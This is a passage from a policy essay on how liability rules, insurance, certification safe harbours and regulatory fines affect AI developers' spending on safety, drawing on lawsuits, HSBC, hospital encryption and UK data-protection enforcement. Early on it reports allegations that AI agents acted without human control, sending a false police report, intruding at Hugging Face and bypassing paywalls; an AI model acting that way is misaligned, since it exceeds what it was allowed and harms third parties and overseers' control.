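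This works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $16 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $1.6 billion a year. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the developer has a 10% chance of a near miss each year, and damages of $16 billion would give it the right incentive. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages would have to be $1.6 trillion, which brings back the original problem. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if near misses are rare, developers may instead need approval before release.

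Recent events suggest that near misses may be fairly common. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that developers were investigating thousands of incidents in which their models acted without human control. In one, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But a false report or a bypassed paywall causes little harm that a court could value in money, and these plaintiffs are seeking an injunction rather than damages.

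American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's proposal could require billions for a near miss that did $1 million of damage, but under this limit the award would normally be in the millions. Courts would also have to estimate how much harm the avoided catastrophe would have done, and Weil admits that the methods for this don't exist yet.

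#### Making rivals pay the remainder

Friedman would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible firm could not. If a catastrophe cost $125 billion and the firm that caused it could pay $50 billion, its rivals would split the remaining $75 billion in proportion to the risk each posed. A rival with 20% of the industry's measured risk would owe $15 billion. A formula based on computing power, model size and revenue could measure each firm's risk, much like the one the US deposit insurer uses to set what it charges banks.

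Developers would then have a reason to watch each other. Friedman expects them to agree on common safety practices, pay for outside audits and share tools that keep models under control, because a tool that makes a competitor safer would also protect the firm that shared it. This could partly fill the gap that ordinary liability leaves in safety research. Other firms would normally pay only once the responsible firm had nothing left, to discourage firms from relying on their rivals' money.

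The proposal relies on developers being able to see one another's risks. According to the November complaint, OpenAI took days to notice its own agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. A rival probably wouldn't have noticed sooner without access to OpenAI's logs, and competitors don't share them willingly. Audits could help, but the industry would have to create them first. Friedman also concedes that shared liability has little effect if courts rarely find the first firm liable. A $16 trillion loss might well exceed what the whole industry could raise.

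Friedman's proposal looks more likely than Weil's to add safety capacity at the largest developers, because it gives them audits and shared tools to buy. Weil's would do more to reward attention to small failures, if the law allowed large enough damages awards.

### When insurers pay for the harm

A developer with full insurance at a fixed premium has less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for any accident. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by refusing to cover a firm that has no release review, sending inspectors, making the firm pay the first part of each loss, or lowering the premium for a firm that tests more. It can also refuse to pay after an accident if the firm ignored the conditions of its policy. Some of these measures lead firms directly to add staff and internal controls.

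In theory, an accurate premium could correct the incentives of a judgment-proof firm. In the worked example, the developer with only 300 to lose spends nothing on safety. If the law required it to carry 1,000 of cover, and the insurer based the premium on the firm's actual chance of having to pay, the developer would spend 13.9 on safety, as much as a richer firm with the same 40% chance of liability.

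Insurers often fall short of this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* collects cases in which they underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. Frontier AI risk is hard to price because the systems change quickly and there are few past losses to learn from. Trout concludes that the best arrangement would be one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers, that covered a few large firms against catastrophe. It would know its clients well and have no competitor to undercut it. Trout doesn't expect the market to create such an insurer without a legal mandate. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is a reason for some caution about the enthusiasm for insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

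Excluding AI risks is much simpler for an insurer than inspecting a laboratory. At the end of 2025, brokers still expected ordinary business policies to cover most small AI losses, such as those from a model's false statements. Few policies mentioned AI, and courts tend to side with the policyholder when the wording is ambiguous. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Since then, a firm's cover for AI losses has depended more and more on whether its insurer has adopted such an exclusion. Policies already exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, so they don't cover some of the worst scenarios.

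The effect of an insurance exclusion depends on whether the firm can pay for the harm it causes. A developer that can pay has to bear the loss itself, which gives it a stronger reason to invest in safety than a badly priced policy would. A judgment-proof firm behaves as it did before, and its victims lose the insurance payout, the only money they might have collected.

### The suits over chatbots

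Lawsuits over self-harm provide the most direct evidence of how AI firms respond to liability. The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. As news of the suit broke, Character.AI announced new safeguards, including a pop-up that directs users who mention self-harm to a crisis line. It also said it had recently hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. In December 2024, days after two more families sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers.

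The judge in Garcia's case let most of the claims go ahead and rejected the argument that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In October 2025 Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November and fund a nonprofit AI safety laboratory. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the case ended in January 2026. Google and Character.AI's two founders joined the settlement, and the defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court filings disclosed no terms and contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers therefore know that Garcia's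 claims survived a first challenge, but not how much they cost the defendants or which safeguards might have defeated them.

OpenAI's changes came even closer to the date of a lawsuit. On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and promising parental controls. It released the controls on 29 September. On 14 October it named an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI.

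The courts have moved more slowly. By early February 2026 a judge had grouped about a dozen suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The new judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers only in August, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service outside product liability law. OpenAI had released its parental controls more than a year before anyone knew which law would apply. If the suits prompted that release, they did so through the threat of damages or bad publicity,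 because no court had yet ruled on the claims.

Courts can occasionally impose a control directly. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Within about a week, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked, but the order covered only that account (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026).

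Later suits have widened the range of harms for which OpenAI might pay. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes two adults who say that ChatGPT led them into psychosis. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that another family blames the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy, on ChatGPT's schedule for reducing her medication. These cases give OpenAI a reason to employ doctors as well as child-safety staff.

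The state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 rely mainly on a different theory, accusing OpenAI of calling harmful products safe (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Among other things, the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. A company can reduce this kind of exposure either by making its products safer or by promising less.

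### Why the timing proves little

Some of the companies' safety work began before the lawsuits, so the lawsuits can't explain all of it. Character.AI had already hired its two heads of safety and content when Garcia's suit became public. OpenAI said in July 2025, a month before the Raines sued, that it had hired a forensic psychiatrist to study how its products affect users.

The companies were also under pressure from officials. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots the day before OpenAI named its expert council. US senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors the day before Character.AI announced its own restriction. Any of these actions could have led to the same changes without a lawsuit,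 though the lawsuits may have helped create the political pressure.

What the companies changed is better evidence of the suits' influence than when they changed it. The Raines asked the court to order parental controls, and OpenAI introduced them, but almost any critic of a chatbot popular with teenagers would have asked for the same thing. Most likely, the suits made both companies act sooner and pay more attention to children. It is harder to judge how much safety capacity the companies added. A psychiatrist on the staff can influence every later release, but a parental control is a feature of one product, and an advisory council can be ignored.

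### A cleaner test from medicine

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compares American soldiers with their family members to separate the effect of liability from other differences between military and civilian hospitals. Soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, but their family members could. In civilian hospitals, both groups could sue. When the military closed some of its hospitals, more soldiers went to civilian ones and so gained the right to sue, while their families already had it.

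One study found suggestive evidence that doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This suggests that the threat of a lawsuit led doctors to provide more care without making patients noticeably healthier.

Liability should change AI developers' behaviour, as it did doctors'. Doctors responded even though insurance usually pays most of any award, and a developer that bears more of the loss itself has a stronger financial reason to respond. The limited benefit of extra precautions is less certain to carry over. Hospitals already had decades of experience with standard care, so an additional scan may add little. AI developers have fewer established precautions, so an extra round of testing is more likely to find something. But it will make the product safer only if someone has the authority to delay the release.

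## Reduced penalties for firms that can show controls

Extra testing can also hurt the firm that pays for it. If testers find a flaw and the product later injures someone, the victim's lawyers will ask for the test reports and use them to argue that the firm knew about the flaw. A developer that logs everything its agents do will find more incidents than one that keeps no logs, but plaintiffs and regulators may find them too. Some laws therefore reduce the sanction for firms that look for problems or have particular controls.

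### When looking for problems raises liability

American companies are generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employees broke company rules. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) distinguishes two kinds of measures a company can take in response. Preventive measures, such as tighter security at a drug warehouse, make wrongdoing harder without changing the chance that anyone discovers it. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. Strict liability gives a company good reason to pay for prevention. Its incentive to police is mixed, because policing reduces the number of wrongs but also makes the company pay penalties for more of those that still occur. Arlen and Kraakman call this second result a "perverse effect" of strict liability.

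Suppose a deployer's AI system causes 10 incidents a year, each doing $10 million of harm, and outsiders discover 20% of them. The firm pays $20 million a year in damages. A monitoring team would cost $2 million and cut the incidents to 6, but its records would lead outsiders to discover 60% of those. Harm would fall from $100 million to $60 million, yet the firm's costs would rise from $20 million to $38 million. Heavier damages would increase the firm's loss from hiring the team. If courts multiplied damages by five to make up for the low rate of discovery, the firm would pay $100 million without the team and $182 million with it.

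Arlen and Kraakman recommend a penalty with two levels. A firm pays the higher one if it neglected to monitor, investigate and report, and the lower one if it did all three. The lower penalty should still equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. In the example, a firm with a monitoring team would owe about $17 million per discovered incident, and its penalties and team together would cost $62 million a year. Setting up a team would save a firm money only if the penalty without one were more than $31 million per incident.

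Arlen and Kraakman would keep the lower penalty substantial rather than reduce it to zero, as a negligence rule does. With no penalty, a firm would ignore the harm that its controls fail to prevent, and would expand a dangerous business too far. It would also lose the incentive that strict liability gives it to take precautions that no court would think to require.

They wrote mainly about deliberate misconduct by employees, which differs from a chatbot giving dangerous advice. The argument about policing still applies, because it requires only that a firm's own records make a successful claim against it more likely.

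### Discounts from courts and prosecutors

The US Sentencing Commission's 1991 guidelines for organisations reduce fines for firms that have compliance programmes and for firms that report their own offences. A court sets a base fine and gives the firm a culpability score, which starts at 5. An effective compliance programme lowers the score by 3 points, and prompt self-reporting with full cooperation and acceptance of responsibility lowers it by 5. On a base fine of $100 million, a score of 5 leads to a fine of $100–200 million, a score of 2 to $40–80 million, and a score of zero or less to $5–20 million. A firm loses the credit for its programme if it finds an offence and unreasonably delays reporting it.

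Arlen and Kraakman thought the guidelines gave firms too little reason to monitor, investigate and report, and doubted that one scheme could suit every kind of corporate crime. The $5 million at the bottom of the scale is far less than the penalty they would leave in place, unless the firm also pays for the harm in another way, such as by compensating victims.

Prosecutors can reduce the penalty further by not charging the firm. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* tells them to ask whether a programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. The September 2024 version added questions about how the firm manages the risks of the AI it uses, what human judgement it compares the AI's decisions with, and how it trains staff to use the technology. These questions mostly concern firms that deploy AI. A bank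 that lets an AI system approve payments, for example, now has a reason to employ someone who can answer them.

### Compliance staff at HSBC

The bank HSBC, for example, hired heavily while it sought and then served out a lenient settlement. In December 2012 it admitted that its money-laundering controls had failed and that it had breached US sanctions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, HSBC's American bank had severely understaffed its anti-money-laundering work from 2006 to 2010, and criminals had laundered at least $881 million of drug money through the bank. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties. Prosecutors filed criminal charges but agreed to drop them after five years if the bank improved its controls under an outside monitor.

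Much of the hiring came before the settlement. The American bank had 92 full-time anti-money-laundering employees in January 2010 and about 880 in May 2012. In its announcement of the settlement, HSBC (2012) called this growth voluntary and quoted the prosecutors' praise for it. It was not entirely voluntary, since the bank was already under investigation and US regulators had ordered it in 2010 to fix its controls. But the timing is consistent with a firm that wanted to have better controls to show prosecutors before they decided how to resolve the case. The bank spent $244 million on anti-money-laundering work in 2011, about nine times as much as in 2009, and the settlement cost nearly eight times the 2011 amount.

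HSBC kept hiring under the monitor. It told BuzzFeed News that its financial crime staff grew from a few hundred in 2012 to about 5,000 in 2017. The first figure must be based on a narrower definition than the one in the settlement documents, which count about 880 people in the United States alone, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the increase is still very large. Hiring also continued for several years after the immediate threat of prosecution had passed, although the bank had to satisfy the monitor throughout.

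The staff did not convince the monitor that HSBC's controls worked. American Banker's *HSBC Hasn't Adhered to Terms of U.S. Prosecution Agreement* reports that one annual review found "commendable progress", but the monitor still could not certify that the bank could detect violations. Prosecutors let the agreement end in December 2017 without pursuing the charges, according to Bloomberg's *HSBC Escapes Prosecution as U.S. Ends 5-Year Deferred Deal* (2017). According to ICIJ's *HSBC moved vast sums of dirty money after paying record laundering fine*, 16 shell companies moved nearly $1.5 billion through the bank's Hong Kong operations, and reports to the authorities lacked crucial information about these customers.

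A similar settlement would probably lead an AI developer to hire testers. HSBC, however, could recruit thousands of people for the familiar job of checking customers and reviewing suspicious payments. A monitor at a frontier developer could easily count the testers but would find it much harder to judge whether they would catch a dangerous model.

### Encryption in American hospitals

Hospitals provide better evidence of what firms buy when a law names a particular control. Breach notification laws in many American states exempt encrypted data, which only someone with the key can read. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) studied 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008. An annual survey recorded whether each hospital used encryption, but not how widely. The data on losses came from a list of publicised cases that volunteers had compiled from news reports and government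 records requests.

In states with a blanket exemption, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38% before the breach law to 52% after it. In states whose laws had no blanket exemption, it rose from 50% to 54%. The exemption was therefore associated with an additional increase of about ten percentage points. As a check, Miller and Tucker looked at states whose breach laws did not cover hospitals. Among these states, hospitals adopted encryption no faster where the law had an exemption, which could not benefit them.

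Some of the ten points may reflect catching up, because hospitals in the exemption states started 12 points behind and finished two points behind. The check does not settle this, since it used hospitals that started from more similar levels. Still, a law that excuses encrypted data from an expensive and embarrassing duty gives hospitals an obvious reason to encrypt, and the check's result is consistent with that.

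The publicised data losses did not fall. In an average year, 1.9% of hospitals had one. Among hospitals of similar size with similar computer systems, those that used encryption were about 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one. Miller and Tucker estimated that the encryption prompted by the exemptions raised the risk by about 1.5 percentage points. They linked the increase to lost equipment and fraud by insiders, and found no clear change in thefts.

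They suggest that employees took less care of laptops they believed to be secure, and that hospitals neglected to control which employees could open the data. They also suspect that hospitals that encrypt for legal reasons do it less thoroughly. In a 2006 case that fits these explanations, a thief took a nurse's laptop from a car in Detroit, with the records of 28,400 patients on it. The records were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

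The finding about losses is weaker than the finding about adoption. An increase of 1.5 points is very large compared with a base rate of 1.9%, and the estimate depends on the assumption that the exemptions affected data losses only through encryption. The study also counted publicised losses rather than the harm they caused, so the theft of a disk still appears in the data even if encryption stopped the thief from reading it. Miller and Tucker accept that encryption very probably limits the harm from stolen data.

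But the hospitals spent money on the control that the law named, and that control did little about careless or dishonest staff. A statute that protected AI developers for running a particular set of tests would probably have the same effect. A narrower exemption can help. New York, for example, withdraws its exemption if someone has compromised the encryption key, so firms there have a reason to protect the key as well as buy the software.

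### A certificate that lowers no risk

A safe harbour can even reduce safety spending. In the worked example, the developer facing a 40% chance of liability (L = 400) spends 13.9 on safety and expects to pay 20 in damages, for a total of 33.9. Suppose it can buy a certificate for 10 that halves its liability without lowering the risk. L falls to 200, the point at which safety spending stops being worthwhile. The developer buys the certificate, spends nothing on safety and still expects to pay 20 in damages, so its total cost falls to 30.

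The developer saves 3.9 a year and its accounts might still show 10 spent on "safety", but expected harm to everyone else rises from 50 to 100.

| Certificate on offer | Fee | Real safety spending | Yearly chance of harm | Firm's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.9 | 5.0% | 33.9 |
| Requires nothing, halves liability | 10 | 0 | 10.0% | 30.0 |
| Requires 25 of real spending, halves liability | 2 | 25.0 | 2.9% | 32.7 |
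| Requires 30 of real spending, removes liability | 2 | 30.0 | 2.2% | 32.0 |
| Requires nothing, but firms without it face double liability | 10 | 13.9 | 5.0% | 43.9 |

The simplest remedy is to make the certificate depend on precautions that lower the risk. A developer would accept a requirement of 25 if that halved its liability. For complete protection it would accept up to 31.9, close to the social optimum of 32.2. So a generous safe harbour can produce more safety than the lawsuits it replaces, provided the certifier can tell real precautions from paperwork. Otherwise, the safe harbour removes the firm's only reason to spend anything on precautions.

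Lawmakers can limit the damage from a poor certifier by raising the penalty for uncertified firms instead of lowering it for certified ones, which is close to what Arlen and Kraakman propose. In the last row of the table, the 10 spent on the certificate is still wasted, but the certified developer faces its original liability and keeps spending 13.9 on safety. Lawmakers could also cancel the protection of a firm that finds a serious flaw and doesn't fix it.

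### Private certification for frontier developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour of this kind for frontier developers. A government would authorise and oversee several private bodies. Developers could choose to submit to one of these bodies, which would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, victims could not bring tort claims (suits for injury or damage) against those developers over customers' misuse of their models. The developers would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

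Ball wants the private bodies to examine the whole firm because developers now update their models almost weekly, so a certificate for one version would soon be out of date. Reviewing the whole firm also favours lasting capacity. Ball hopes to encourage safeguards such as monitoring for illicit requests, defences against users who try to evade a model's restrictions, and research on keeping models under control. The private bodies could also pass safety information between competitors, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

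Ball argues that competing certification bodies could try different methods and adapt faster than a government agency. Critics of private certification expect these bodies to compete by lowering their standards, since developers choose which one to use. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but the protection it offers from misuse claims is worth little to a developer that expects to defeat them anyway, as OpenAI hopes to do in the suit over the shooting in Florida. Strict certification would attract developers only if courts had first made misuse expensive for them.

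### California's SB 813

California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, then removed most of the benefit to firms. Under the original version, nobody could recover damages for injuries from a certified AI model or application unless the defendant had acted intentionally. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier itself.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in its certified self-driving cars and deploys them anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The analysis adds that a deployer would be better off not checking a certified system for dangers, because what it learned might make a later injury look intentional. The safe harbour would therefore have worsened the problem Arlen and Kraakman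 wanted to solve, which is that firms avoid looking for risks when what they find could increase their liability.

Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary regulation and that independent experts could keep safety standards up to date. The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already take good standards into account, so firms needed no immunity. Industry groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet, a trade association, preferred established standards bodies.

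In April 2025 the author agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that a developer of certified AI had taken due care, which a plaintiff could rebut with evidence. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), dropped that presumption too. The governor signed it on 9 September 2026. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", but developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The auditor may take payment from the firm it audits, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

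A firm therefore gets some evidence it can use at trial, but no guarantee. If such an audit lowers the developer's chance of liability from 40% to 35%, the developer's total cost falls from 33.9 to 31.2. It would therefore pay at most 2.7 for the audit, and would cut its safety spending from 13.9 to 11.2 unless the auditor insisted on more. The weak benefit makes the law a poor reason to build new capacity, but it also limits how much safety spending an empty audit could displace. Audits may appeal more to firms that need them for another purpose, such as winning customers. An Illinois bill would require large frontier developers to have an annual audit of their compliance and internal controls, and California's law directs the agency to let such reports serve both purposes where practicable.

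Ohio's legislature has considered a stronger incentive. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, House Bill 628 would give developers and deployers of verified AI a rebuttable presumption against liability for injury or damage it causes. California may instead require developers to accept outside verification, whether or not it protects them in court. In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations for compulsory safety standards and independent testing (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

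Other states have offered protection to firms that follow a recognised risk framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Texas AI law of 2025 protects a firm that discovers its own violation through adversarial testing, or through an internal review if the firm substantially follows NIST's framework or a similar one. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, offered a comparable defence to firms that also fixed the violation. These provisions reward firms for looking for violations, which a discount for holding a certificate does not. But the Texas defence applies only to cases that the state's attorney general brings under that law, and a plaintiff in an ordinary injury suit can still ask for the test reports.

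## Fines: how often, how large and for what

A regulator can fine a firm whose carelessness has not yet hurt anyone. How much fines increase firms' safety capacity depends on how often the regulator imposes them, how large they can be, and what conduct they cover. Lawmakers often change several of these at once, which makes their separate effects hard to measure.

In the worked example, a fine of $20 million is enough to make a firm buy a control that costs $10 million a year, given a 50% chance that the regulator notices its absence. If the regulator inspects less and the chance drops to 5%, the fine has to be $200 million. Larger fines can therefore make up for fewer inspections, but only up to the legal cap. If the law caps the yearly fine at $50 million, the regulator must catch at least one offender in five. If the cap is $1 million, no amount of inspection is enough, because a firm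 that is certain to be fined still saves $9 million by going without the control.

Frequent fines also lead managers to revise their own estimate of the risk when they see other firms pay, an effect this arithmetic leaves out. If the maximum fine is high but no regulator has ever imposed it, managers have to guess the risk.

What a firm can be fined for determines how it can avoid the fine. If fines are for causing harm, the firm can prevent the harm or conceal it. If they are for lacking a control, it can install one, whether or not the control works well. If they are for breaking a published promise, it can keep the promise or publish a weaker one.

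### Two reforms in Britain

The most direct evidence on fines and hiring comes from British data protection. *(Under) Investment in Cyber Skills and Data Protection Enforcement* (Koutroumpis, Ravasan and Tarannum, 2022) covers more than 5,000 actions that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, took against businesses between 2012 and mid-2018. Most of the actions were mild. In an average year the ICO gave advice in about 330 cases, asked for a single corrective step in about 480, and issued about five fines.

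Koutroumpis and colleagues ranked industries by how many of their firms had faced any of these actions, and treated the top quarter as highly exposed. They used difference-in-differences to compare job advertisements in exposed and less exposed industries within the same local labour markets, before and after two reforms.

The 2015 reform concerned the rules on electronic communications, which cover marketing calls, texts, emails and cookies. Until then, the ICO had to prove that a breach caused substantial damage or distress to issue a fine. Afterwards, a serious breach was enough. The maximum fine stayed at £500,000, but fines became more frequent because the ICO no longer had to prove harm.

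The 2018 reform raised the ceiling for data protection fines to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £10 billion, the maximum went from £500,000 to £400 million.

In exposed industries, the share of job advertisements asking for cybersecurity skills rose by 26% after the first reform and by 52% after the second, relative to other industries. The share was about 1% in 2015, so roughly one more advertisement in every 400 asked for these skills after the first reform, and one more in every 200 after the second.

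The two reforms overlap too much to attribute the 26% to the frequency of fines and the rest to the higher ceiling. The European Union adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which raised the ceiling, in April 2016. In the local labour markets, the difference between industries became clear only in 2017, when firms were already preparing for the larger fines. The other reform mostly concerned unwanted marketing, so it would also be a little surprising if it had led firms to hire many security specialists.

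The effect of the second reform is also hard to isolate, because the 2018 law did more than raise the maximum fine. It also required firms to notify the ICO of a personal data breach within 72 hours, which made breaches harder to hide. Hiring kept rising even though the ICO's fines and enforcement notices became less frequent as the law took effect, so the higher maximum fine and the duty to notify probably explain much of the increase.

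The national figures are another reason for caution. In 2015, security jobs made up 1.06% of advertisements in the exposed industries and 1.32% elsewhere. By 2019 both figures were 1.42%, so the exposed industries had only caught up. They moved ahead in 2020, with 1.74% against 1.45%. About half of their relative gain since 2015 came in that year, when the pandemic sent office workers home and many firms had to secure remote access quickly. Banks may have needed more new security staff for this than factories did, regardless of the ICO's actions.

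Still, exposed and less exposed industries had followed parallel trends before 2015, and the effect of the second reform remained at 42% when the sample included only services. The fines very likely raised demand for security staff, but the size of the increase is less certain.

### Which firms responded

Koutroumpis and colleagues could follow about 4,000 firms over time. The increases among these firms were larger, at 37% after the first reform and 73% after the second, but they started from a much lower level. Security jobs averaged only 0.14% of a firm's advertisements in a given area, so even the 73% increase amounts to about one more security job per thousand advertisements.

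The increase came from firms that depended heavily on data, as measured by the digital skills they sought before the reforms. Firms below the median on this measure showed no significant change. This makes sense, since a firm with few personal records faces little risk under a data protection law.

Cash mattered more after the second reform than after the first. After 2015, firms with plenty of cash and firms with little both advertised more security jobs. After 2018, the response roughly doubled among the cash-rich firms but stalled among the others. Unlike a judgment-proof firm, a firm short of cash may take the threat of a larger fine seriously and still be unable to pay the salaries of more security staff.

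The reforms may also have discouraged new firms from entering some industries. In exposed industries, the yearly entry rate fell by up to 1.4 percentage points, compared with an average of 12%, and the exit rate rose by up to 0.9 points, compared with an average of 7%. Part of the rise in the industry-wide share of security jobs could therefore be due to firms with few security staff disappearing. These exits can't explain the whole rise, because the results for individual firms show an increase too.

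Frontier developers resemble the firms that responded most in that they are young, depend on data and can raise large amounts of money. Small AI startups look more like the firms that couldn't keep up. These findings suggest that a high maximum fine would lead the largest AI companies to hire more safety staff but discourage some smaller ones from starting. California has limited the second effect by applying the main duties of its frontier AI law only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

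### What the advertisements miss

Some of the advertised jobs may have stayed empty. In a British government survey from 2020, firms in the cybersecurity sector called 35% of their vacancies hard to fill. Counting advertisements also misses firms that retrain existing staff or hire contractors.

The study also used a broad definition of a security job. It counted any advertisement that asked for at least one of 87 skills, which ranged from analysing malicious software to data privacy and information governance. An advertisement for a data protection officer, whom GDPR requires many organisations to appoint, could easily qualify. Such an officer may improve a firm's security or may mostly handle compliance paperwork, and the data don't show which.

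The UK government's *Impact of GDPR on cyber security outcomes* is somewhat reassuring. Most organisations in its survey were spending more on cybersecurity than three years earlier, and most had introduced new or better procedures and technical controls. But these results were self-reported, and the survey had no comparison group outside GDPR's reach. Neither study shows whether the exposed firms later lost less data.

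### How one firm's fine affects its neighbours

With five fines a year, hardly any of the firms that advertised more security jobs can have paid one. The rest must have responded to the law, to the ICO's milder actions or to what happened to other firms.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured how fines affect compliance among American pulp and paper mills. When a regulator fined one mill for water pollution, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. The other mills in the state responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Shimshack and Ward attribute this to the regulator's reputation, since a fine shows every manager in the state that the regulator is willing to impose one. Non-monetary sanctions, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect.

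*Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008) found that fines also reduced pollution at mills already well within their limits. This qualifies the simple model in which a firm meets a rule and does no more. A mill's discharges vary from week to week, so a manager who wants to avoid an accidental violation has to aim below the limit.

A first fine against a frontier developer could have a similar effect, even if it was small. There are few such companies, their lawyers follow the same cases, and each would learn that the authorities compare a developer's reports with its promises. The effect is less likely to be the same size. Mills in one state use similar equipment and regularly report their discharges in standard units, so each can tell how close it is to a fine. A developer has no comparable way to measure how close it is to a violation, especially if it isn't sure what the rule requires.

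### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it penalises. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of them began charging parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections at those centres roughly doubled and stayed at the higher level after the centres dropped the fine. Lateness changed little at the four centres that never had a fine.

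The usual explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and once there was a fine, they saw lateness as a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and that they learned from the fine that the consequence was 10 shekels, which was less than they had feared.

There are good reasons to doubt that large companies behave like these parents. A company's lawyers and accountants estimate the cost of breaking a rule before any regulator sets a fine. Regulators can impose heavier penalties for repeated violations, which the day-care centres did not do. Fines also reduced violations among the paper mills.

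But the second explanation could apply to AI developers. A developer that does not know how a state will react to a broken safety promise may imagine something drastic. If a statute sets a low maximum, the developer knows how bad the direct penalty can get. The guilt explanation may also apply, since many safety researchers at these companies believe the work matters for its own sake. If managers start to treat a skipped test as a $1 million expense, those researchers might find it harder to argue that the test is simply necessary. No study has tested this.

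### AI fines compared with revenue

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature first passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down. The European Union's AI Act sets a much higher maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

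For scale, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day.

| Law | Main grounds for a fine | Maximum | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Failing to publish or follow a safety framework, missing reports, false statements | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Missing reports, false statements | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
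| EU AI Act, for model providers | Breach of the duties on general-purpose models, misleading answers to the regulator | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to 11 days |
| UK data protection law, for comparison | Breach of data protection rules | 4% of worldwide yearly turnover or £17.5 million, whichever is higher | Up to 15 days |

The figure of 11 days' sales overstates the EU ceiling for a fast-growing company, because the Act bases the ceiling on turnover from the preceding financial year. If revenue has grown eightfold since then, the largest possible fine equals less than a day and a half of current sales.

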